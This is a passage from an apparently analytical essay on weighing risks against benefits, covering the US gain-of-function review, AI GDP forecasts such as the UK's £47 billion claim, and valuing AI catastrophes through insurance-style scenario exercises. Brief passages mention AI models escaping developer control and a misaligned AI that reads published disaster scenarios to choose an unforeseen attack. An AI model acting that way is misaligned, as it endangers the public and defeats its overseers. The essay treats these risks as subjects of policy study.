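The gain-of-function review was meant to move past rival calculations by scientists with a stake in the outcome. Lipsitch and Inglesby had asked that people with no personal stake direct the risk assessment. On 5 May NSABB (2015) unanimously approved a framework for it, and Gryphon spent eight months on the work. Casagrande (2016), who led the study, describes its three parts in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* as a "quantitative" assessment of accidents, a "semi-quantitative" assessment of security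 threats such as theft, and simply a "benefit assessment".

Gryphon avoided the dispute about accident rates by comparing the risk of working with a modified strain to the risk of working with a natural one. Suppose 1 in 50 workers infected with the natural strain would spread it, compared with 1 in 10 for the modified strain. The modified strain is then five times as risky however often workers are infected, because the infection rate is the same for both strains and cancels out.

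This kind of comparison cannot show whether a risk is acceptable, since five times a negligible risk may still be negligible. The result also depends on the strain chosen for comparison. In a talk to the National Academies a month later, Casagrande discussed using the 1918 pandemic virus as the comparison strain. Many modified strains would look mild compared with that virus, which killed tens of millions of people.

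Benefits are harder to treat in this way, because nobody can say what an experiment will discover. Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted this but pointed out that scientists and funders judge the likely value of proposals every day. They wanted reviewers to compare two research programmes with the same budget, one that includes the risky experiments and one that spends the money on safer influenza research, vaccines and surveillance. This comparison needs no money values, and only the extra benefit of the first programme would count against its extra risk. Unforeseeable discoveries would not favour the first programme, because safer research may also produce them.

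The process had weaknesses too. NIH commissioned the assessment and, according to NSABB (2016), also oversaw the contractor, although about 18 of NIH's own projects may have fallen under the pause. Outsiders had little time to respond. Klotz (2015) had less than a month to comment on about a thousand pages, so *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report* covers only the chapter on accidents. Publishing a long quantitative analysis does little good if critics cannot finish reading it before the decision.

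The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) met on 24 May 2016 to finalise its advice (NSABB, *Meeting Summary*, 2016). It concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies carried risks serious enough to need extra oversight, namely those likely to produce a pathogen that is both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. The board recommended an additional review of such proposals before funding, and said the government should not fund those whose benefits did not justify the risks. It set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and did not subtract risks from benefits.

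In effect, people used the numbers to help sort experiments by danger, then weighed the dangerous ones against benefits described in words. Sorting requires only relative risks, so it is a sounder use of weak data than calculating a net total. Australia's Productivity Commission similarly proposed focusing on how much AI adds to existing risks, which doesn't require agreement on the absolute chance of disaster.

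The quantified risks did not lead to a ban. In December 2017 the US health department adopted a review process much like the one the board had recommended, and NIH lifted the pause. This suggests that people don't always give more weight to numbers than to words. But one case proves little about how officials weigh evidence, especially as most of the scientists giving advice understood the benefits well without a figure.

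### What has replaced that system

The government revised the rules in 2024, but on 5 May 2025, a day before the revision was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. The order suspended federally funded work that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. By September the deadlines had passed with no new policy (Reason, 2025). The replacement came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

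The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research because, it says, the potential benefits do not outweigh the potential risks. The policy gives no figures for either. It bars an experiment if the work seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of seven kinds of result, such as a more transmissible agent, and serious harm to society "could" follow. Purely computational research, including the development of models and software, is mostly exempt.

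Under this definition, reviewers judge how likely the experiment is to produce a more dangerous agent, but need not estimate the chance that the agent escapes. Lipsitch and Fouchier could therefore classify the same experiment the same way while disagreeing 40 million-fold about the danger. Reviewers avoid an argument that no data can settle, but they also disregard a laboratory's safeguards, however good, when deciding whether its work falls under the ban.

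Projects that might meet the definition go to a single independent review body, which must disclose its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. The body should normally make a recommendation within 90 days and must report publicly each year. It may audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work falls outside the rules. These arrangements answer some of the complaints about the 2015 process, in which the main funder of the research had hired the assessor. The deadline for setting up the body was 18 October 2026, and funding agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. The suspension under the 2025 order continues until both the guidance and the review system are in place.

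The American Society for Microbiology objected that the banned categories are broad enough to hamper the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Lipsitch had given the 2025 order cautious support, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported. He was less sure about the policy that followed. It could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", he said in a news story excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Wording such as "substantial risk" allows that range because one reviewer can take it to mean 1 per cent and another 30 per cent without either noticing that they disagree.

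Better accident data would help whichever rules apply. In August 2026, NIH (2026) proposed that the institutions it funds report every incident at the two highest containment levels, as well as confirmed or potential infections of laboratory staff. The proposal would extend NIH's biosafety rules from genetic engineering to research on naturally occurring agents that cause human disease. More complete reports would improve the accident count, the numerator of the accident rate in both chains. Lipsitch and Inglesby, as well as Fouchier, noted a flaw in the denominator: the American record lumped together laboratories at different containment levels. To calculate an accident rate from the reports, NIH would also have to collect the hours that people work at each level.

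## Testing the benefit figure

The gain-of-function review described the benefits of research in words because nobody could predict what an experiment would discover. AI's discoveries are just as hard to predict, but AI policy documents usually state its benefits in money. Each of these figures depends on a chain of assumptions, as the estimates of laboratory escapes did, and some of the assumptions are guesses.

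### Forecasts from 1 to 45 per cent

The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the 2026 Economic Report of the President, includes a table of studies that estimate how much AI will raise GDP. The version below adds a column showing who produced each estimate.

| Study | Producer | Rise in GDP | Period | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | Academic economist | 0.9% to 1.6% | 10 years | US |
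| Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025) | University research group | 1.5% | 10 years | US |
| Oxford Economics (2024) | Consultancy | 1.8% to 4% | 8 years | US |
| McKinsey (2023) | Consultancy | 2.4% to 4.1% | Long run | World |
| Alonso and colleagues (2022) | IMF economists | 4.7% to 19.5% | Long run | US |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | Investment bank | 7% | 10 years | World |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers (2025) | Consultancy | 1% to 15% | 10 years | World |
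| Aldasoro and colleagues (2024) | Central bank researchers | 20% to 45% | 10 years | US |

The rows are not strictly comparable because they cover different areas and periods. The White House's text also gives the PricewaterhouseCoopers range as 8 to 15 per cent. Even so, the forecasts differ enough to support almost any policy. The lowest implies that AI adds about 0.1 per cent a year to output, which statisticians could barely detect, and the highest implies nearly 4 per cent a year. For comparison, the White House cites a 2010 estimate that information technology had raised American GDP by about 14 per cent.

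A ninth study, by the economist Robin Hanson in 2001, has no figure in the table. Hanson calculated that an economy in which AI could do every human task would grow by 45 per cent a year and double in less than two years. The other studies assume that AI replaces only some human work.

### Why the forecasts differ

Many forecasters start by multiplying the estimated share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average saving on each task. *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026), a paper by IMF economists, reports that studies put the share of tasks between 23 and 80 per cent and the productivity gain on each between 15 and 55 per cent. Multiplying the low figures gives about 3.5 per cent, and multiplying the high ones gives 44 per cent.

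Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gets a result below that range because he excludes tasks that AI could do but a person could still do more cheaply. He estimates that about a fifth of American work is exposed to AI, but that firms would find it profitable to automate less than a quarter of that within ten years, or just under 5 per cent of the economy. Experiments suggested that AI cuts labour costs by 27 per cent on the tasks it helps with. Because wages are only part of the cost of a task, Acemoglu reduces the saving to about 15 per cent. Multiplying 5 per cent by 15 per cent gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.7 per cent over a decade. Santander's *The macroeconomic effects of artificial intelligence* reports the same 0.7 per cent under conservative assumptions, and a GDP gain of 1 to 1.15 per cent if investment keeps pace.

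Goldman Sachs assumed that AI could automate about a quarter of current American work and that most firms would adopt it. If Acemoglu had assumed a quarter of tasks instead of a twentieth, his method would have given a gain of nearly 4 per cent before any extra investment and between 5 and 6 per cent with it. The difference in the share of tasks therefore explains most of the gap between his forecast and the bank's 7 per cent.

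Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements add spillovers between industries. They treat AI as a permanent rise in productivity in every sector, with larger gains where work is more exposed to AI. Suppose each industry makes 1 per cent more from the same inputs, and half of its costs are purchases from other industries. Its suppliers' savings lower its costs by a further 0.5 per cent, their suppliers' savings by 0.25 per cent, and so on, for a total of 2 per cent. Higher productivity also makes investment more profitable, which raises output again.

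In the central scenario of Bellon and colleagues, AI raises British output by about 8 per cent after ten years, but firms become only 1.4 per cent more efficient at using labour and capital. Most of the rest comes from firms buying more equipment and software. An analyst who counts the whole 8 per cent as a benefit should subtract the cost of those purchases, and some of the money will go to foreign suppliers.

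The benefit figure also depends on how quickly firms are assumed to adopt AI. The blog Conversable Economist summarises forecasts for the G7 economies from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Slow adoption would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. If firms adopted AI as fast as people adopted mobile phones, and its abilities also expanded, it would add up to 1.3 points. Labour productivity in the G7 grew by 0.6 per cent a year from 2014 to 2023, so even the slow case would be a marked improvement.

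### How £47 billion a year lost its conditions

In January 2025 the British government announced that AI could be worth £47 billion a year to the country. The source appears to be a two-page box in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2024), where the economist Marina Tavares models the British economy under two scenarios. In one, AI greatly helps workers whose jobs it complements, and output rises by almost 10 per cent. In the other, AI also raises productivity across the economy, and output rises by 16 per cent. Most of the gain arrives in the first decade. Tavares gives the yearly productivity gain as 0.9 to 1.5 per cent, which compounds to roughly 9 to 16 per cent over ten years.

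In the same passage, Tavares qualifies the estimate by attributing the gains to Britain's digital infrastructure, skilled workers, capacity for innovation and regulatory framework. The model also predicts that incomes would rise by 2 per cent for low earners and almost 14 per cent for high earners, which would widen inequality. Bloomberg's *IMF Expects UK Economy to Be Big Growth Winner From AI Boom* (2024) repeated both the range and the warning about inequality. Three months later, the IMF's *United Kingdom 2024 Article IV Consultation* (2024) listed AI adoption as an "upside risk", meaning it could push growth above the forecast.

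The UK government's *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025) used only the higher rate. It said that AI could raise productivity by "as much as" 1.5 percentage points a year "if AI is fully embraced", and that the gains could be worth "up to an average £47 billion" a year over a decade. On the same day, the trade journalist Horton (2025), in *UK government promises to revolutionise public services through AI*, repeated the £47 billion figure without mentioning the decade.

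| Condition | IMF, April 2024 | UK government, beside the £47bn | Horton, beside the £47bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower rate of 0.9% a year | Yes | No | No |
| "If fully realised" | Two scenarios | Yes | Yes |
| Period of a decade | Most of the gain | Yes | No |
| Depends on Britain's strengths, including its regulation | Yes | No | No |
| Wider inequality | Yes | No | No |

The government did not show how it calculated the £47 billion, so readers cannot tell exactly what it measures. One calculation that fits starts from 1.5 per cent of British GDP, which was about £43 billion in 2024. In an economy growing by 2 per cent a year, the same percentage would average about £47 billion over a decade. On that reading, AI would add £47 billion of output each year on top of the previous years' additions. By the tenth year the economy would be about £470 billion a year larger, close to the IMF's 16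 per cent.

IMF economists have since become more cautious. Bellon and colleagues cite an estimate that AI will raise Britain's total factor productivity by 0.1 to 0.5 per cent a year. They project that output will rise by 8 per cent after ten years, which is below both of the 2024 scenarios and assumes that the government has already dealt with slow planning decisions, high energy costs and a shortage of finance for growing firms. The two papers use different models and periods, so the lower figure may not entirely reflect a change of view. But anyone who cites £47 billion as the IMF's estimate is using the top of a range that IMF economists no longer use as their central case.

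### What the statistics show in late 2026

Evidence from the United States in the four years since ChatGPT's launch shows a large investment boom and, so far, a small effect on productivity.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how much the data centre boom had raised US GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent because the United States imports most of the equipment. Including the effect of higher share prices brings the total to about 0.6 per cent. Furman called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large" and left them out of the calculation.

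This weakens an argument in the Economic Report. The White House calculated that AI investment had added to GDP at an annual rate of 1.3 per cent in early 2025, "seemingly ruling out the lowest few estimates" in its table. But those estimates mostly concern firms' gains from using AI, while the 1.3 per cent measures spending on building it. Investors can spend heavily on a technology that later disappoints, as they did with railways.

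Productivity growth is harder to interpret because it depends on the measure used. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that output per hour grew by about 2.5 per cent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while total factor productivity, adjusted for how hard firms worked their staff and machines, grew by 0.07 per cent. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, concludes that AI has had a small effect on national productivity and that the recent improvement mostly began before generative AI spread.

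Other economists are more optimistic. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that AI is entering a "harvest phase". The theory behind this is the J-curve, in which a new technology lowers measured productivity while firms reorganise and raises it later. Furman accepts part of it. In an interview with the Chinese business outlet Yicai (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*), Furman estimated that AI had added perhaps half a percentage point in total since 2019, but expected yearly growth in labour productivity to rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 per cent. That would leave output per hour about 10 per cent higher after a decade than it would otherwise be. In the same article, Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD disagreed, calculating that total factor productivity had fallen in 2026.

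These data cannot show whether a ten-year forecast is right, but they are evidence against any claim that AI is already adding several per cent a year to output. The low forecasts also have a weakness, because the 27 per cent saving they use comes from experiments with the chatbots of 2023. Carollo and colleagues note that newer models complete much longer software tasks, and think large and lasting productivity gains are likely.

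### Four tests

A reader who finds a figure for AI's benefits in a policy document can ask four questions about it.

1. Does the policy cause this gain, or would AI bring it anyway?
2. Is the figure a ceiling or a central estimate?
3. Who produced it, and what did they leave out?
4. Does it assume the same AI capability as the section on risk?

#### Policy or technology

Suppose AI is worth £47 billion a year to Britain and a new safety rule slows its uptake by 2 per cent. The rule costs 2 per cent of £47 billion, or £0.94 billion a year. A critic who counts the whole £47 billion against the rule overstates its cost fiftyfold. If each year adds another £47 billion to the annual gain, as in the calculation above, the loss grows to about £9.4 billion a year by the tenth year, which is still 2 per cent of the gain.

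Losses may not be proportional to uptake, however. Bellon and colleagues assume that uncertainty about regulation holds back 20 per cent of potential AI adoption in Britain. Halving that uncertainty would raise output after ten years by 1.72 percentage points, on top of the 8 per cent gain. Ten points of adoption would therefore increase the gain by about 22 per cent. At that rate, losing two points would reduce the gain by about 4.3 per cent, raising the estimated loss from £0.94 billion to £2 billion.

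This result supports critics of regulation better than the £47 billion does, because a specific reform would cause the gain. The gain is 1.72 per cent, worth about £50 billion a year by the tenth year. Its weakest assumption is the 20 per cent, which the IMF economists took from the share of executives who reported significant regulatory limits in a survey. That share does not measure how much adoption is lost. The reform the economists model also clarifies what firms may do and keeps the substantive safety requirements, so a clear safety rule could speed up adoption instead of slowing it.

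#### Ceiling or central estimate

The British figure is a ceiling, as the words "up to", "as much as" and "fully" show. Australia's A$116 billion estimate assumes a productivity gain that the Productivity Commission thought AI would probably exceed. Comparing a best case for growth with a middling case for harm biases the analysis, as does comparing an average growth forecast with the worst imaginable disaster. If only a ceiling is available for benefits, the fair comparison is with a high estimate of harm, and the document should also give a central case for each.

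#### The producer

Companies that sell AI produced several of the largest British figures. According to the IET's *AI could boost the British economy by £400bn by 2030, Google says*, Google's estimate left out possible job and business losses in the transition. TechRadar's *AI could give the UK a productivity boost worth billions of pounds* reports an estimate of £119 billion a year from the software company Workday, two and a half times the government's ceiling. BCG's *The UK’s £1 trillion AI opportunity methodology* gives £400 billion to £1 trillion over a decade. The consultancy advises firms on adopting AI, though it counted only what current systems can do and called its figures conservative.

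A producer's interest is a reason to check the assumptions, but it does not show that they are wrong. The highest forecast in the White House table came from central bank researchers with nothing to sell, while those from the consultancies Oxford Economics and McKinsey were near the bottom. Governments have interests too, and the White House chapter ends with an account of how the administration's policies will help America lead in AI. That account includes the Council of Economic Advisers' estimate that deregulation across the economy could raise GDP by 6 to 17 per cent by 2045. Unlike the forecasts in the table, this is an estimate of a policy's effect, but it covers far more than AI and includes no estimate of the harm that the repealed rules prevented.

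#### The same AI on both sides

The White House chapter excludes artificial general intelligence, on the grounds that AI able to do every human task would cause explosive growth and a very different world. It deals with "narrow" or "specialized" AI. The exclusion removes Hanson's growth of 45 per cent a year from the benefits, and it also removes the scenarios in which people lose control of systems more capable than themselves. In this respect, it treats benefits and risks consistently.

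Excluding general AI still leaves some catastrophic risks. A specialised system might help somebody make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and the chapter has no section on these risks. The boundary is also unlikely to hold for the ten years that most of the forecasts cover. The White House notes that five leading developers aim to build general AI or something beyond it, and that future AI will probably be very different from today's.

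BCG's figures are based on current capabilities, so they should be compared with the risks of current systems. The OECD's 1.3 points a year is based on expanded capabilities, so an analyst who uses it should also consider what a malicious user could do with them. Anyone who includes Hanson's growth rate has to include the dangers of machines that can replace every worker. A later section covers how to weigh such growth against a risk of extinction.

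### Incredible certitude

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, calls the habit of reporting uncertain forecasts as exact numbers "incredible certitude". One of his main examples is the US Congressional Budget Office's 2010 forecast that President Obama's health care legislation would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The office gave Congress a single figure, although the result depended on how millions of patients, employers and insurers would respond to an untested law.

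Manski describes several forms of the habit, and the AI forecasts illustrate three of them. In "dueling certitudes", analysts publish exact but contradictory figures that depend on different assumptions, as in the White House table. In "wishful extrapolation", they apply a finding well beyond the conditions that produced it, for instance from an experiment with customer service staff to a whole economy. In "media overreach", news outlets report an estimate without its qualifications, as they did with the £47 billion.

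Manski proposes starting with assumptions that nearly everyone accepts, reporting the wide range they allow, then adding stronger assumptions one at a time and showing how each narrows the range. Readers can stop where they no longer believe the assumptions. The table applies a simple version of this method to the rule that slows uptake by 2 per cent. Each row converts a yearly productivity gain into pounds on the same basis as the £47 billion, and the columns show the two possible effects of slower uptake.

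| Estimate of AI's gain to Britain | Value per year | Rule's cost if the gain falls by 2% | Rule's cost if the gain falls by 4.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, 1.5% a year | £47bn | £0.94bn | £2.0bn |
| IMF 2024, lower rate, 0.9% a year | £28bn | £0.56bn | £1.2bn |
| IMF 2026, 8% over ten years | £24bn | £0.48bn | £1.0bn |

The rule costs roughly £0.5 billion to £2 billion a year. Including the IMF's lowest productivity estimates or the OECD's slow-adoption case would widen the range. So would uncertainty about the 2 per cent, which is invented here and would be the hardest figure to find in practice. This range is less striking on a cover page than £47 billion, but it estimates the cost of the rule, which a minister deciding on it needs to know. Manski's criticism applies equally to anyone who gives a single figure for the chance of an AI catastrophe.

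### Delay has victims too

Revising a benefit estimate downward does not eliminate the benefit. Deaths caused by a late treatment matter as much as deaths caused by an accident, but they are harder to count because nobody can identify the victims. A regulator who approves a dangerous product can expect an inquiry, whereas one who delays a useful product seldom hears from the people it would have saved. An analyst who counts the accidents a policy prevents but not the treatments it delays makes the same mistake as one who counts economic growth but leaves out catastrophic risk.

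Some of these gains are already visible. The 2026 progress update on the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* reports that AI helps the National Health Service halve treatment time for stroke patients and assists with a third of its chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans. GDP also misses part of what people gain from a technology, because much of the value of a free or cheap service never appears as spending. Smith's *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (2026) cites studies that found large benefits to consumers from online shopping and to households from good internet access. A growth forecast can therefore understate the benefit as well as overstate it.

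The loss from delay can be large even after the tests. Suppose AI helps develop a drug that will prevent 5,000 deaths a year, and a testing rule postpones it by three months. The delay results in 1,250 deaths, a loss of $12.5 billion at $10 million per death. If the rule has only a 1 in 10 chance of delaying the drug, the expected loss is 125 lives, which is still serious for a single rule. Like an estimate of catastrophic risk, this calculation depends on a probability that nobody has measured.

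The answer also depends on which systems a rule covers. A requirement to test the most capable new models for dangerous abilities would not take a stroke-scanning tool out of a hospital, but a broad licensing scheme for medical AI might. To count the people harmed by delay, an analyst has to identify the products the rule would hold up and estimate for how long.

Matt Clifford, the entrepreneur who wrote the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), argued more broadly for speed. He judged that the risks of investing too little in AI "seem much greater than the risks from the opposite", and called investment a "crucial asymmetric bet". He reasoned that Britain would still gain from today's systems if progress slowed, but that if it continued, a country without a stake in advanced AI might find that others make the important decisions.

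Clifford put no figure on the loss from falling behind, and the argument has the same structure as the case for precaution about catastrophe. Both are arguments for accepting a moderate, fairly certain burden now to avoid a severe, uncertain loss later. A government that accepts this reasoning for a large investment in computing cannot consistently dismiss it as too speculative as support for a safety test. Likewise, a government that acts on an unquantified risk of disaster should also listen to an unquantified warning about falling behind.

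The two losses differ in how far a country can recover from them. A cure that arrives a year late still helps everyone who falls ill afterwards, though not the patients who died in the meantime, and an economy can make up some of its lost growth. Clifford is concerned that a lost position in a fast-moving industry may be permanent. To test that claim, an analyst would need evidence on how often countries that were late to adopt past technologies caught up, and at what cost.

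## Describing a catastrophe and valuing the loss

Analysts can often estimate the size of a catastrophic loss before they know its probability, though they usually leave catastrophes out of their totals because nobody knows how likely they are. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. A virus that spread and killed in the same way would do similar damage whether or not an AI model had helped somebody design it. The figure is rough, since it assumed 625,000 American deaths, about half the number since confirmed, but it gives the loss from one kind of AI disaster to within a factor of a few.

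### Deciding what counts as a catastrophe

A loss estimate needs a defined event. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

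Shulman and Thornley set the threshold for a "global catastrophe" at 5 billion deaths, 100 million times the threshold in SB 53. A probability estimated for one definition can't be used for the other. Multiplying the chance of an SB 53 incident by the loss from a global catastrophe gives far too large a number, and the mistake is easy to make because both documents use the word "catastrophic."

Legal thresholds work well for deciding which incidents a company must plan for or report, because officials can check afterwards whether 50 people were hurt. They work less well for valuation because they set a minimum without specifying how much worse an event could be. An analyst can address this by using several levels of loss, such as the 10,000, one million and one billion deaths suggested earlier for comparing AI rules.

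Another approach is to borrow a threshold that a government already uses for other hazards. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts events in which people lose control of AI systems into three degrees. The mildest, "deviation", covers harm too small or too brief to reach the economic threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security uses for national-level events. Officials can use a shared threshold to compare an AI incident with the other dangers they plan for.

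### A radioactive bomb in Atlanta

According to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, insurers generally stopped covering terrorism after the September 11, 2001 attacks because they thought the possible losses were too high for the premiums they charged. Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Insurers must now offer businesses this coverage, and the federal government pays most of the losses from a very large attack. Since insurers have few past attacks to learn from, the Treasury writes an imaginary one each year and requires them to estimate what it would cost, an exercise it calls a data call.

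*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) opens with a scenario from 2024. At 11 a.m. on a Tuesday in September 2023, a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta and scatters radioactive caesium. The Treasury specifies the bomb's size, the wind speed and the districts under the plume. Insurers estimate the property damage, the business lost while buildings stay closed, and the medical costs of employees in the area.

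The Treasury specifies the bomb and the street corner so that an insurer can look up which of its customers have buildings under the plume and add up what it would owe them. The Treasury does not ask how likely the attack is, and the chance of that exact bomb on that exact corner is practically zero.

The U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) describes a scenario in which terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, and disable a large cloud provider with malicious software. Insurers must assume that buildings within 100 metres are a total loss, and that a quarter of cloud services return after 18 hours, half after 36 hours, three quarters after three days and all within a week.

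The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) gives insurers' loss estimates for a hypothetical attack on a data centre in Ashburn. The total is about $14.6 billion, compared with $1.5 billion for the previous year's scenario in Newark, New Jersey. Property damage and injured workers account for only about $1.6 billion of the Ashburn total. Cyber policies, which mainly pay for business that customers lose while the cloud is down, account for about $12.9 billion. An analyst who described the scenario only as "an attack on a data centre" might have counted the damage to the buildings and missed about nine tenths of the loss.

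These insured losses are still far below the full social cost and are best treated as a minimum, because they include only what insurance policies would pay. The Treasury excludes small insurers and usually leaves out legal liability because it is so hard to predict, although one estimate put liability at 12 per cent of the losses from September 11. Deaths are valued at the compensation due to workers' families, whereas a cost-benefit analysis would value 1,000 deaths at about $10 billion.

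### Dark speculation

Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his co-authors propose "dark speculation", which would apply this method to AI and add the step that the Treasury leaves out. One team writes a detailed scenario of an AI disaster. A separate group of underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, estimates how likely the disaster is over a given period and how much it would cost. The organising agency combines their estimates with the record of real incidents, publishes the result, and commissions the next scenario.

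In the model behind the proposal, every possible disaster is unimagined, imagined but yet to happen, or already observed. Each round moves an event from unimagined to imagined. The expected yearly loss is the sum of each observed or imagined event's frequency multiplied by its average cost, so it excludes unimagined events.

Suppose AI failures have caused a $2 billion outage about once every five years, an expected loss of $0.4 billion a year. A scenario team then describes an AI-assisted attack, and the underwriters estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $500 billion loss. That adds $0.5 billion to the expected annual loss, for a total of $0.9 billion. Someone who relies on the record alone would estimate $0.4 billion, and an analyst who has thought casually about such attacks, and so captures a fifth of the extra risk, would estimate $0.5 billion.

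The gain in accuracy depends on the underwriters' errors averaging out to zero. If they tend to overrate vivid disasters, every new scenario pushes the estimate further upward, because no scenario can lower the total. Carpenter and colleagues try to prevent this by separating the underwriters from the team that writes the scenarios, so that the underwriters have no stake in a story and can assign it a probability close to zero. This safeguard seems sensible, but there is no evidence yet that it works.

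Underwriters would also have to estimate the loss and the probability at different levels of detail. They need a precise scenario to estimate the loss, but any precise scenario has almost no chance of happening, so the probability has to cover a whole class of events, such as any AI-assisted attack on a city's transport. If two scenarios belong to the same class and each receives the full probability of that class, the agency counts the danger twice.

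Carpenter and colleagues list further problems. Disasters may cluster or trigger one another, but the model treats them as independent. Scenario writers may prefer dramatic events or ones they already understand. Terrorists or a misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) could read the published scenarios, and such a system might choose a form of attack that nobody had written about. Keeping some scenarios secret would reduce that danger but prevent outsiders from checking them.

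Even without any numbers, writing out a scenario as a series of steps lets planners look for places to interrupt it. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it on New York subway trains that carry 5,000 people. Planners could, for instance, monitor what people ask of such models, check laboratory supplies or warn passengers.

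### An annual exercise for AI, and the limits of insurance

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, August 2026) proposes that the US government run an annual data call for AI catastrophes. The existing programme for terrorism costs $4 million to $7 million a year. Insurers with $10 million or more in relevant premiums have to answer, and at least 90 per cent do. By one estimate, more than 700 took part in 2017, compared with 57 firms in a 2023 exercise at Lloyd's, the London insurance market.

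Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI catastrophe could be far larger and less predictable than a bombing, but they give three reasons to try insuring against one. First, insurers already estimate losses from cyberattacks and disease, and those estimates carry over to cases in which AI plays a part. Second, terrorism also looked uninsurable in the autumn of 2001, and it now has a thriving insurance market. Third, any other policy for advanced AI would also have to be scaled up quickly. They add that underwriters would calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible scenarios.

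The argument about carrying estimates over is the strongest, for the same reason that the cost of Covid-19 is useful. The success of terrorism insurance is weaker evidence, because the government pays 80 per cent of an insurer's losses above its deductible. Insurers have learned to bear a limited share of the risk, which is easier than pricing all of it. Underwriters can assign a low probability to an implausible scenario only if somebody asks them for one, and the Treasury does not.

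The size of the loss is a harder limit. The terrorism programme caps the combined liability of insurers and government at $100 billion a year. Losses in one modelled attack on nuclear power plants exceeded $240 billion. The $16 trillion cost of Covid-19 was 160 times the cap, and no insurer has experience of estimating a loss that large.

The private market for AI insurance is also young. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers lack the data on AI losses they need to set prices. EconoFact cites a 2025 report that OpenAI could not buy as much insurance as it might need for potential lawsuits. The research institute GovAI is more hopeful about ordinary failures. Its *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer policies worth billions of dollars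 by 2030 if the industry cooperates, but it treats catastrophes as a separate problem.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn high interest but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thinks the government would have to require AI developers to buy catastrophe cover from a specialised insurer, ideally one the developers own jointly. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a stake in the answer, though his article concedes that most policies exclude such risks today.

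A bond price or an insurance premium could eventually give analysts a market estimate of some AI risks. Analysts couldn't use either to value human extinction, because no one would be alive to receive a payout. For losses on that scale, economists use what people would pay to avoid a small chance of dying.

### What a 1 per cent risk of death is worth

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts with the usual value of $10 million for a statistical life. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, it comes to roughly 5 per cent of GDP a year.

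That is the value of removing the whole risk, but the $10 million is meant for much smaller changes in risk. People cannot keep paying at the same rate as the risk grows, because they run out of money. Jones allows for this by assuming, as Weitzman did, that losing a dollar hurts more the poorer a person is. Jones then models how much a society should spend each year before a single moment when AI may kill everyone.

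| Input | Baseline | Range Jones tried |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of that risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

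At the baseline values, the model's recommended spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year, or 1.58 years' GDP over ten years. Each full year's GDP spent halves the remaining removable risk, so the removable part falls from 0.5 to about 0.17 per cent and the total risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent.

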